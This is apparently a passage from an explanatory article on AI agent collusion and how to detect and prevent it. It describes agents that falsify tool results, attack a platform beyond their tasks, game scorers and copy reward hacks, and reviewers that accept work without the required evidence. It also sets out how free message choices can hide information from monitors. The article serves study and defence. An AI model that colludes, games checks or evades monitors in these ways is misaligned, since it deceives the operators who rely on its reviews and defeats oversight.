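Agents told to collude often planned to do so but didn't follow through, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Coalitions built on Kimi K2 gained little even when they could choose their tickets first. They passed up better options, which the researchers attribute to poor coordination. In other tests, some coalitions hurt themselves when both members went for the same task. Such failures should not reassure designers much, since agents that coordinate better could carry out the same plans. However, in the tests without encouragement to collude, larger models gained less from the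 private channel than smaller ones.

Measuring collusion by the loss to the team can also miss coalitions that benefit themselves without hurting the team. In the hospital task, one agent controls the shared supplies. Some coalitions that included this agent had instructions to help themselves while leaving the team's overall result intact. They largely succeeded. Overall regret was close to that of an honest team, and the coalition usually came out ahead. The measure of coalition advantage detected these cases.

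Alice and Bob's auction has the same ambiguity. If its purpose is to give the item to whoever values it most, their pact causes no loss, because Alice wins either way. If its purpose is to raise money for the seller, the loss is 5. Anyone measuring collusion therefore has to state what the protocol is for, which the rules about messages don't specify. The advantage measure also requires the auditor to know beforehand which agents to treat as a coalition, as Nakamura and colleagues did because they had created it.

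The researchers also tested two defenses. In one, a language model read the private channel and reported any coalition planning to the whole team. Among agents instructed to collude, this cut the coalition's average advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. In the other, agents could see a reliable record of a colleague's availability while several colluders spread false claims about that availability. The share of cases in which agents believed the claims fell from 8 in 40 to none.

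The reliable record helps against coalitions that depend on lies, but Alice and Bob didn't lie. An auctioneer could discover a pact like theirs by reading the bidders' private messages, if they make the pact on a channel the auctioneer can read. An employer can require its own agents to use such a channel, but a seller can't require this of other companies' bidders and may do better to set a minimum price.

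## Coordination that no single run reveals

The record of Alice and Bob's auction does not reveal their pact, but records of other auctions might. If Bob regularly bid for similar items when Alice was absent and stayed out when she was there, each auction would look normal on its own, but the pattern across them would be suspicious.

### Two acceptable traces

The same is true of the payment protocol. Suppose the payer has one piece of code reviewed twice, in separate runs and under different names:

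```
run 1   code submitted by the reviewer's usual partner   →   "accept"
run 2   the same code submitted by a stranger            →   "reject"
```

Both traces conform because the protocol allows either verdict, and an honest reviewer could have reached either one on borderline code. Comparing the traces suggests that the verdict depended on who submitted the code, but it doesn't prove collusion. The reviewer may simply trust a familiar name. An agent built on a language model can also answer the same question differently on two occasions, so the payer would have to repeat the comparison many times. A conformance check judges each trace by itself, so it could not detect that the verdict might depend on the submitter.

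The standard definition of a system without such dependences comes from Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, who in 1982 considered a computer shared by users with high and low security clearances. Their requirement, noninterference, is that removing the high users' commands must not change anything the low users observe. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, restate it as a condition on T, the set of all traces the system can produce:

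```
for every trace t in T there is a trace t′ in T such that
    t′ contains no inputs from high users, and
    t′ looks the same as t to low users
```

Whether t is acceptable therefore depends on whether the system can also produce t′. No list of acceptable traces can express that, so Clarkson and Schneider use a list of acceptable systems, which they call a hyperproperty:

```
trace property P :   T ⊆ P     every trace is acceptable by itself
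hyperproperty H :    T ∈ H     the set of traces is acceptable as a whole
```

Hyperproperties need not involve secrets. A requirement that the average response time over all runs be at most one second is also a hyperproperty, because a slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast.

### A system that gives away its secret

Clarkson and Schneider give a small example. A system holds a secret bit, h, and outputs 0, 1 or the value of h, choosing freely among the three. The policy is that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. The system satisfies it, since both outputs are possible whatever h is. A second system always outputs h:

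| Secret | Output | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Possible | Possible |
| 0 | 1 | Possible | Never happens |
| 1 | 0 | Possible | Never happens |
| 1 | 1 | Possible | Possible |

The second system reveals its secret every time, but the first system could have produced each of the second's traces. So any check that examines traces one at a time and passes the first system must also pass the second.

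The second system is a refinement of the first, meaning it settles choices the first left open. Refinement can never break a trace property, but as this example shows, it can break a hyperproperty. This affects agent protocols because a standard such as A2A leaves many choices open, and each agent settles them in its own way. If the rules guarantee that no payment precedes an acceptance, every agent that follows them preserves that guarantee. But a proof that the rules keep an agent's visible choices independent of its secrets might not hold for a particular agent that follows them.

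The policy in the example is also weaker than it looks, because it covers only which outputs are possible, not how likely they are. If the first system picks its three options equally often, its output matches the secret two-thirds of the time, so an observer learns something about the secret even though the system satisfies the policy. A stricter policy would compare probabilities. For an agent built on a language model, an analyst would have to estimate these probabilities from many runs.

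A designer cannot require noninterference between all agents, because a reviewer's verdict has to depend on the worker's report. The designer must therefore state which influences are legitimate. For example, the verdict may depend on the code but not on the submitter's name. This is easier to test with software agents than with people, because an operator can often restart an agent from the same point with one fact changed.

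Rose and colleagues considered building such a comparison into their definition of collusion, so that agents would collude only if removing some message between them would have prevented the harmful action. But a monitor can't always rerun events without the message, so they settled for a weaker definition. It requires communication and harmful actions by every member of the group, but not proof that the communication caused the actions.

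### Two secure parts that leak together

Even if an analyst could show that each agent keeps its secrets, the agents together might leak them. Generalized noninterference extends noninterference to systems that make random choices. It requires that any secret inputs the system can receive are compatible with any public events it can produce, so that nobody can work out the inputs from the events. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed that two systems can each have this property while the system formed by connecting them lacks it.

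In a simplified version of the classic example, two programs, A and B, exchange confidential messages, and A also receives confidential messages from a user. Each program sends a random number of messages until A publicly announces that counting is over. Each then publishes whether the total number of messages it sent and received was odd or even.

Neither A's answer nor B's reveals by itself what the program received, because each program might have sent any number of messages. But when the two are connected, every message between them adds one to both totals, while the user's messages add only to A's. Suppose the user sends three messages and the programs exchange six. A's total is nine and B's is six, so A publishes "odd" and B publishes "even". Anyone who sees two different answers knows that the user sent an odd number of messages. The random messages that hid each program's inputs no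 longer help, because they change both totals equally.

The trouble comes from feedback, since each program's outputs are the other's inputs. *The composability of non-interference* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition when there is no feedback, and gave a method of connecting systems that preserves it when there is. If B sent its messages to a third party instead of to A, they would appear only in B's total and would still hide its inputs. But AI agents that review, negotiate and ask one another questions create feedback all the time.

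McCullough's solution was a stronger property called restrictiveness. Roughly, a system must be able to hide the effect of each secret input through its later behavior, whatever public input comes next. B fails this test because a confidential message might arrive just before A's announcement, leaving B no time to hide it by sending another message. McCullough (1990) explains in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* that restrictive systems connected to one another form a restrictive system.

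McLean (1996) points out in *A general theory of composition for a class of "possibilistic" properties* that information-flow properties are neither safety nor liveness properties, so the usual composition principle doesn't apply to them. Information flow therefore needed its own composition theorems, and these require a proof about each part of the system. For a language model, the proof would have to show how the model responds to every possible sequence of inputs, which is far beyond current methods.

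### What a transcript cannot show

Suppose a monitor reads every message the agents exchange. When the rules let an agent choose between messages, its choice can carry information to anyone who knows what the choice depends on. A choice between two acceptable messages can carry up to one bit, and a choice among eight can carry up to three. The monitor can see that the message is acceptable, but it can't see which message the agent would have sent if the agent had known something different.

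Stricter rules reduce the number of choices, and collusion-free protocols remove every choice except the moves of the game itself. But the remaining choices are often the reason for using an agent. A reviewer, for example, has to be able to choose between "accept" and "reject". In *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, Tailor (2026) proposes certifying an upper limit on hidden information, but also derives a lower limit on how much colluders can convey if the rules leave them several acceptable options.

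This limits what a monitor can rule out, but agents won't necessarily use every free choice or use it well. Clumsy coordination may still be easy to spot. The limit also assumes that the monitor reads every channel the agents have.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents shared a message board while working on a benchmark of hacking tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board in under a week. About 700 of the agents later attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

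Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake, and the attack grew out of their search for a way to fool the automated scorer. According to METR, the attack's main purpose seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway.

The board let the agents divide up the work. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to gain information for the others. An analyst who assumed that each agent acted only to raise its own score would not have expected these experiments.

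A reader of a single transcript could have seen an agent using a board that should not have existed. The scale of the coordination became clear only when investigators examined the board's messages and about 1,300 transcripts together. The transcripts were not fully reliable either, because about 7% contained tool results that agents had falsified. METR found only small falsifications but could not rule out others that were harder to spot.

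OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, a small part of the agents' activity was missing from the data, and the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. But the basic finding doesn't depend on fine judgments about the agents' motives. A model of the test that treated the agents as isolated would have left out the board, so even if someone had correctly proved that no agent in the model could influence another, that conclusion would have been false for the real system.

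### Reading the models' internal states

If colluding agents can avoid saying anything suspicious, a monitor might look inside the models instead. While a language model reads and writes, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in them. Rose and colleagues trained probes to tell colluding agents from honest ones, then combined the probe scores of all the agents in a group.

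The researchers trained the probes on data from 50 scenarios in which four agents discuss a decision and vote. In the collusion runs, two of the agents had a private channel for planning and instructions to steer the vote while hiding their cooperation. They then applied the probes, without retraining, to six other kinds of group work, such as code review and news writing, and to a blackjack game in which one player secretly passed information to a partner through ordinary table talk.

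They report accuracy as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen collusion run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the best of five scoring methods for each model:

| Model | Committee votes | Other group work | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
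| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

An operator would have to pick a method before knowing which one works best. For GPT-OSS in the blackjack game, the five methods had AUROCs from 0.99 to 0.40, which is worse than guessing. A method with a high AUROC can also miss many collusion runs when false alarms are kept rare. In the other group work, the best method for Llama caught only 38% of collusion runs when the researchers allowed false alarms in 1% of honest ones.

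Monitors that read the table talk usually did much worse. One based on Qwen3 flagged one of the 20 dishonest games and none of the honest ones. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 40 games, honest and dishonest. It separated them perfectly when given examples of this kind of cheating, but caught 11 of the 20 dishonest games when its examples came from the committee votes, like the probes' training data. The table talk did contain evidence of cheating, but the monitor needed examples of the same kind of cheating to detect it reliably.

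### Instructed to collude or deciding to

In Rose and colleagues' training data, every colluder had instructions to collude and no honest agent did. A probe could therefore score well by recognizing the instructions, regardless of what the agent decided. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tested this by adding agents that received the same instructions, along with a note saying they had decided to refuse. A probe trained by the original method could not distinguish these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46).

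Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with refusers among its honest examples. It separated the two groups perfectly, but the probe's AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instructions and private messages from the text the model read. Unfamiliar input could explain part of the drop, but the result suggests that the probe had relied mostly on the removed text.

They also found that timing had inflated earlier results. After a vote, a rule that checked whether anyone had voted for the colluders' option reached 0.990 without looking inside a model. Before the vote, when that rule had nothing to check, the original type of probe caught 6% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 86% for the probe trained with refusers.

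Reading the discussion would not have been enough to detect the collusion either. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the group's preferred option before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman's classifier detected only 5% of attempts, even though it was given the option every member had supported in every round. Most of the attempts that left no sign in the discussion failed, which limited the harm.

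The researchers looked for the decision to collude by giving agents identical instructions and letting each one choose whether to join. A probe trained on those choices still separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 after the instructions were gone. The best version of the probe caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. If one run in a thousand involved collusion, an operator with 10,000 runs a day could expect four or five genuine alarms and about a hundred false ones each day.

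Recognizing instructions is still useful when the operator can't see them, such as when an outsider has hijacked an agent. Probes can also respond to a goal that isn't in any prompt. When Mohsin and Rahman trained the goal of colluding into a model's weights, the probe that had relied on instructions separated those agents from honestly trained ones with an AUROC of 0.995. But its alarm threshold no longer worked, and it flagged 21% of the runs with honestly trained agents. The probe may also have detected some other trace of the training.

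Collusion that nobody requested is harder to test. Rose and colleagues studied two agents that judged each other's work, though a software fault kept them from seeing enough of it to judge it properly. The researchers counted collusion in 229 of 480 rounds. Three of their five methods did no better than guessing, and the best reached 0.73. They could not tell whether the agents had colluded deliberately or just judged badly.

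Mohsin and Rahman's probe also performed at chance on other runs from this setting, while a simple word-count classifier reached 0.89 because the agents discussed their collusion openly. Rose and colleagues found such talk in only two of their 229 rounds, but they looked only at the agents' explanations of their verdicts and later reflections. A probe that reads activations may therefore miss collusion that is plain in the messages, so an operator would need to monitor both activations and messages.

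Rose and colleagues also simulated part of the July incident to see whether probes would detect agents sharing solutions on a message board. Across 1,152 runs, only four agents posted a solution, too few to show whether the probes can detect such sharing.

Probes also require access to the activations of every agent in the group. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* notes that developers have this access for their own models, as does anyone who runs an open-weight model. A payer that hires a worker and a reviewer from two other companies usually would not have that access.

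## Agents that check one another

A payer that cannot inspect a reviewer's internal workings can still hire several reviewers and follow the majority. A dishonest reviewer then needs accomplices to get bad work approved. In 1982, computer scientists worked out how many dishonest members a group can tolerate in a closely related problem.

### How many traitors a group can withstand

Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagine an army whose generals surround a city and communicate only by messenger. One of them, the commander, orders the others, his lieutenants, to attack or retreat. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors who may send anything to anyone. The loyal generals need a procedure that meets two conditions:

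- All loyal lieutenants follow the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, they follow the order he sent.

The generals stand for computers in a network, and the traitors stand for broken computers, which may send conflicting information to different parts of the system. If messages are unsigned, the loyal generals can be sure of reaching agreement only when there are more than three times as many generals as traitors. Four generals can withstand one traitor, seven can withstand two, and a hundred can withstand 33.

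A group of three generals cannot withstand even one traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack", and Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said "retreat". If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 must attack. If the commander is the traitor and sent the lieutenants different orders, Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages, so he still attacks. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 obeys his order to retreat. This breaks the first condition, that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order.

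With a fourth general, the three lieutenants can tell one another what they heard and follow the majority. If one lieutenant lies, two of the three reports each loyal lieutenant has are still correct, counting the order he received himself. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants have the same three orders and so make the same choice. Lamport and colleagues extended the impossibility to larger groups by having each of three generals simulate a third of a larger army. If 3m generals could withstand m traitors, three could withstand one, which is impossible.

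The guarantee covers any coalition of traitors up to the limit, however well they coordinate, but not a coalition with even one more member.

Signatures remove the limit. If nobody can forge the commander's signature, Lieutenant 2 cannot misreport the order, and the loyal generals can agree no matter how many traitors there are. Agents can sign their messages too, but this agreement only means that the honest participants end up with the same information. If a worker tells every reviewer that the tests passed, the reviewers can agree on what it said without knowing whether it is true.

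A vote on the verdict is also less robust than the bound may suggest. Lamport and colleagues point out that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and they argue that neither decision could then be called bad. That is reasonable for a battle plan, but a program either has a fault or doesn't, so one of the two verdicts is wrong. Suppose two of seven reviewers collude, which is within the bound. If three of the five honest reviewers reject a faulty program and two miss the fault, the colluders can get it accepted by four votes to three.

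### Seven copies of one reviewer

The bound depends on how many participants are faulty, whatever the reason. If seven reviewers run on the same language model and that model overlooks a certain kind of bug, all seven may be faulty even if none of them is a traitor.

Suppose each reviewer misses a serious bug 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority of the seven will miss about 0.3% of such bugs. If they always miss the same bugs, the majority will miss 10%, which is no better than paying for one reviewer. Copies of the same model probably fall somewhere in between, since a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

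*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) cites research in which models of the same family more often converged on the same choice without communicating. This is only indirect evidence about reviewers, because models that make the same choices may not miss the same bugs. In a game where one model played both reviewers, every agent eventually stopped following the rule for reviews, which is stronger evidence that copies can fail together.

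### A reviewer that loses points for obeying

*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies that game, which another group designed. Two agents work together for ten episodes. In each episode, both do a task, such as analyzing code or searching data, and then review each other's work. A reviewer may accept the work only after receiving the complete log of what its peer did, and must otherwise reject it. But the logs run to thousands of characters, and each agent can send only about a thousand, so a reviewer that follows the rule has to reject every time.

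After each episode, the agents learn how they scored. A verdict earns 10 points if it matches the truth about the peer's work, whether or not the reviewer saw any evidence. The peer is right about 87% of the time, so the expected scores are:

```
accept without the log     10 × 0.87  =  8.7 points
reject, as the rule says   10 × 0.13  =  1.3 points
```

At first, the agents obeyed and rejected. They then learned that they were wrong and wrote a private note that they could read in later episodes. By the fourth episode, one agent had written, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing". It accepted, and after the score went up, it kept accepting.

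Luo and colleagues ran this with the model Qwen3.6-27B on ten sequences of tasks. Every agent had accepted work without the log by the sixth episode. Both agents did so in 65.0% of all episodes, and in almost all episodes after the sixth.

The researchers call this collusion, although the agents need no agreement and may not intend to deceive anyone. Each can learn separately that accepting work is rewarded. For someone relying on the reviews, the result is much the same as in the payment example, where the worker and the reviewer approved each other's work unread. The feedback to the reviewer is accurate, but it is based on whether the work was good, while the rule concerns whether the reviewer had grounds to say so.

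An obvious remedy is to punish a reviewer heavily when it accepts bad work. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong rejection costs 1, and a wrong acceptance costs 1 + λ, where λ is the extra penalty. If the peer is right with probability p, accepting without evidence still pays better whenever

```
λ  <  ( 4p − 2 ) / ( 1 − p )
```

When the workers are 87% accurate, the extra penalty has to exceed about 11 points. At 95% it has to exceed 36, and at 99%, 196. The more accurate the workers are, the harder it is to make reviewers check them this way, and the right penalty changes whenever the workers' accuracy does.

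### Rewarding the evidence

Luo and colleagues trained the model with a reward that depends on whether the log arrived:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log arrived, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log arrived, work wrong | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

If the log does not arrive, a reviewer now scores higher by rejecting, however often its peer is right. If the log does arrive, a correct verdict earns more than a rejection made without looking, so always rejecting does not earn the best score. A simple text comparison determines whether the log arrived, so no language model has to judge the reviewers.

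The agents still saw the old, misleading scores during training, and only the signal that adjusted the model changed. The researchers also applied that signal step by step, crediting a private note, for example, with the quality of the verdict that followed it in the next episode. The agents' own tasks needed a separate reward for correct answers. When the researchers left it out of a shorter training run, task success was 80.8%, compared with 86.7% when they included it.

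The full training reduced the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log from 65.0% to 1.0%. Their success at their own tasks barely changed, from 87.0% to 86.5%. In further runs where the log could be sent, the trained and untrained models both accepted about 92% of the time once it arrived, so the trained model had not simply learned to reject.

Even when their partner was an untrained copy that accepted freely, the trained agents accepted without the log in only 8.5% of verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent in the same position. Over the ten episodes, trained agents learned 164 times that a correct refusal had been "wrong", and untrained agents 50 times. Some trained agents still wrote notes in favor of relaxing the rule, but they acted on only 9% of those notes at the next verdict, while untrained agents acted on 72% of theirs.

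These results are strong, but they come from one game. The agents were trained and tested under the same kind of rule, although the training also worked when the researchers reworded the rule or changed the message limit. A text comparison can't enforce a rule such as "accept only if the design is sound". Even in this game, when the log could be sent, trained agents accepted without an exact copy of it in 33% of verdicts, down from 47.5%. Nearly two-thirds of those acceptances followed a log that was at least 90% complete, or complete but in a slightly different format.

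Even a complete log may be false, so Luo and colleagues suggest using signed tool outputs or append-only logs, like the attested records described earlier. A reviewer may still not read a genuine log carefully.

Anyone who can check whether the log arrived could enforce the rule without training anybody, by using software to block every acceptance that lacks a log. In this game, both the software and reviewers who obey the rule would block all the work, good and bad, because the rule requires a log and the channel cannot carry one.

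### What remains when the reward stops

Cahyono used a version of the same game, with shorter conversations, to study what happens after the habit has formed. Each pair played until both agents had twice accepted work without the log in the same episode. Cahyono saved the pair's history at that point and resumed it several times, changing one thing each time. There were 15 saved histories for each of three models. The table shows how often both agents accepted without the log afterwards:

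| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for each unverified acceptance | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

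Pairs that had never received a reward never approved each other's work without the log, so the reward was needed to start the habit, but the agents' memory was enough to continue it. Telling the agents that the reward had stopped and that the verification rule still applied made little difference to two of the models.

Deleting only the past conversations from memory ended the practice in GPT-6-Luna, roughly halved it in Gemini and had no effect in DeepSeek. If an operator clears only an agent's chat history, the practice might therefore persist because of the agent's notes or the reasons it gave for earlier verdicts.

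Cahyono also replaced one agent in each pair with a copy that had no memory. With the reward stopped, the newcomer always rejected, so the two never approved each other's work. But the agent that stayed still accepted in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts, in the order of the table. With the reward running, the newcomer soon learned to accept. GPT-6-Luna pairs returned to approving each other's work within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs when one experienced agent stayed, compared with two of 15 when both were new. Gemini showed a similar gap. DeepSeek pairs returned to it every time, whether or not an experienced agent stayed.

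The most effective fix was to let the agents obey the rule. Cahyono told the agents that they could now send complete logs, and planted faults in one agent's work. Despite its history, the other agent accepted the faulty work in only two of 135 cases.

These results all come from pairs that had already fallen into the habit, so the rates may overstate how persistent it is in general. A summary was also the best evidence these agents could get, and accepting it was a sensible response to an impossible rule until the reward stopped. Some Gemini and DeepSeek pairs did make explicit agreements, as when one agent proposed to "accept if our conclusions seem reasonable", but they had nothing to gain from approving bad work. A worker and a reviewer who trade approvals for money have an incentive to do so, and a wider channel would not remove it.

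### Juries that a coalition can capture

Larger groups can let their members punish cheats. In December 2026, Google DeepMind published *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, a study of 100 agents that worked on 71 mathematical conjectures and kept their proofs in a shared library. The agents wrote the proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check them. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026) describes more than 200 simulations under 37 sets of conditions.

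Without a governance system, 44% to 50% of the proofs were fraudulent. With one, the agents had every fraudulent proof retracted and every offender expelled, and they punished no honest agent. Nobody had specifically told them to monitor one another.

When the dishonest agents coordinated, however, a coalition of about half the group could take over peer juries and use them to expel honest agents. Independent juries and juries of designated "police" agents resisted this better.

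Simple arithmetic suggests why half is the danger point. Suppose jurors come at random from a large group and decide by majority. The chance that dishonest agents hold the majority is:

| Dishonest share of the group | Jury of 5 | Jury of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 21% | 9% |
| Half | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 79% |

A larger jury protects honest agents when less than half of the agents are colluding, but helps the coalition when more than half are. The limit on traitors in Byzantine agreement is lower, at one third, because traitors can also confuse loyal members about who said what. Jurors who all see the same record don't have that problem, so a coalition has to outvote them.

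Expulsion makes capture worse because it changes who can sit on the next jury, which a wrong verdict on one piece of code does not. If 50 of 100 agents are dishonest and they expel ten honest ones, they make up 56% of those who remain and can win the next jury more easily.

Independent juries and police only help if they are honest. In *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), agents from several organizations shared a simulated society where one organization could run a central host that judged complaints. The host protected the other organizations' agents while it was honest. When the organization running it cheated, the host let through 71 crimes by that organization's agents. It upheld none of the 42 complaints against them and all 55 of the organization's false reports against innocent agents.

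The study used a single model, and most of the crime came from one agent whose prompt had encouraged it. The agents also had no way to attack the protocol itself. Reporting an offender was risky, because criminal agents later targeted the agents that had reported them.

### Cheating that spreads

More agents can also turn bad without being recruited. An earlier DeepMind run in September 2026 also had 100 agents and 71 conjectures. One agent discovered how to fool the grading software, and the trick reached the others through their shared library in 27 minutes, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. About a quarter of the agents responded by auditing the others, boycotting them or filing complaints.

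Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this kind of spread directly in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. They could submit correct code anyway or report the test, but their instructions forbade writing code just to pass it.

When agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of everyone's previous submissions, which labeled code that passed the tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

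An accepted cheat gives other agents both permission to cheat and a method for doing it. Permission alone has an effect. When the record was empty but the instructions stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with four of 68 without that sentence. Agents also copied cheats that were labeled as rejected in the record, which suggests that the method matters too, since a rejected cheat still shows how to pass the test.

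A good reviewer can reject cheats without stopping agents who see them from cheating too. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, so a payer who judged it by its verdicts would have found it almost perfect. But 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, even though the cheat they saw was nearly always labeled "rejected".

Warnings from honest teammates worked better. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One message that named the faulty test and the rule reduced this to 12, and a second reduced it to two. Warnings were less effective when the official record already marked the cheat as accepted. In that case, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat carried no label.

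Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. The cheating rate rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds where honest agents stayed silent, but reached 12% where they posted warnings. Agents cheated 44% of the time if they had at least one cheating neighbor and 2% of the time if they had none.

The habit sometimes carried over to a new problem. When the new problem started with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. But in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

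One of the six commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A payer might therefore prefer reviewers built on different models, so that one model's weakness doesn't affect all of them. Choosing the right models is harder, because in another study that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

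Every task in these experiments was a programming problem with one bad test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Copying a cheat undermines a guarantee that depends on a maximum number of faulty members, though it isn't collusion in itself, since the agents needn't coordinate. A group of 100 with ten cheating agents starts well within the Byzantine limit and may be far outside it a few rounds later.

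### What agents can learn about one another

Agents have to see one another's work to check it or to learn that somebody cheated. If they can also predict one another's decisions, they may find it easier to keep a pact. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study this with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two agents are each supposed to report the other's misconduct. Each agent's payoff is:

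| | Other stays silent | Other reports |
|---|---|---|
| It stays silent | 2 | −1 |
| It reports | 3 | 0 |

Each agent does better by reporting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested agents both report and get 0, although they would each get 2 if both stayed silent. This dilemma helps the designer, because cooperation between the agents would be collusion.

The incentives change if each agent is a program that can read the other's code before it acts. A program called CliqueBot cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so two copies both stay silent. Neither owner gains by switching to a program that reports, because the other program would detect the change and report too.

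A second program, DupocBot, can cooperate with programs that aren't exact copies of it. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and reports otherwise. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that two DupocBots will both find a proof and cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs. This holds even though the setup looks circular, since each seems to need a proof about the other's search.

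Real agents rarely have this much information. An agent might know only that the other runs on a model from the same family, or have seen how it behaved in a few tests. Duclaux and colleagues therefore give each program probabilities for which of eight programs it faces. A program cooperates only if it is confident enough that the other is one it would cooperate with. Duclaux and colleagues measure transparency as the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that this information removes.

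When programs required 80% confidence, cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. At a transparency of 0.47, both programs reported in every equilibrium, meaning every combination of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. At 0.48, an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared, and simulated populations in which the more successful programs became more common all ended in full cooperation. The threshold was 0.14 or lower for programs that required only 50% confidence, while programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

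Some information does not help colluders. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other observes, the stable outcomes of fixed strategies are the same as in the ordinary game. A player's partner can then plan a betrayal without changing what the player sees, so the player cannot punish the betrayal in advance.

The eight programs are toys, as the researchers acknowledge, and a language model doesn't search for proofs about its partner. Some of the outcomes also depend on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs must be. Under the opposite assumption about that problem, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single clean threshold. The results give a reason to test whether real agents collude more when they know more about one another, but not an estimate of how much more.

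There is also a strong case for letting outsiders see what agents do. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) points out that collusion may be invisible to any individual agent, and proposes signed, tamper-evident records of conversations that monitors can inspect. In DeepMind's September run, some agents could audit the others only because they had access to the others' work.

These aims are compatible if the monitor can read information that the agents cannot. In the payment example, a reviewer that sees the code and the test record, but not the author's name or past verdicts, would have trouble keeping a pact to trade approvals. A monitor could still see the names and compare the runs.

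Some information is hard to give to only one side. Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers examine it with probes, but it also lets other agents study it. Two copies of the same model may be able to predict much of each other's behavior, even if the operator hides their names and records.
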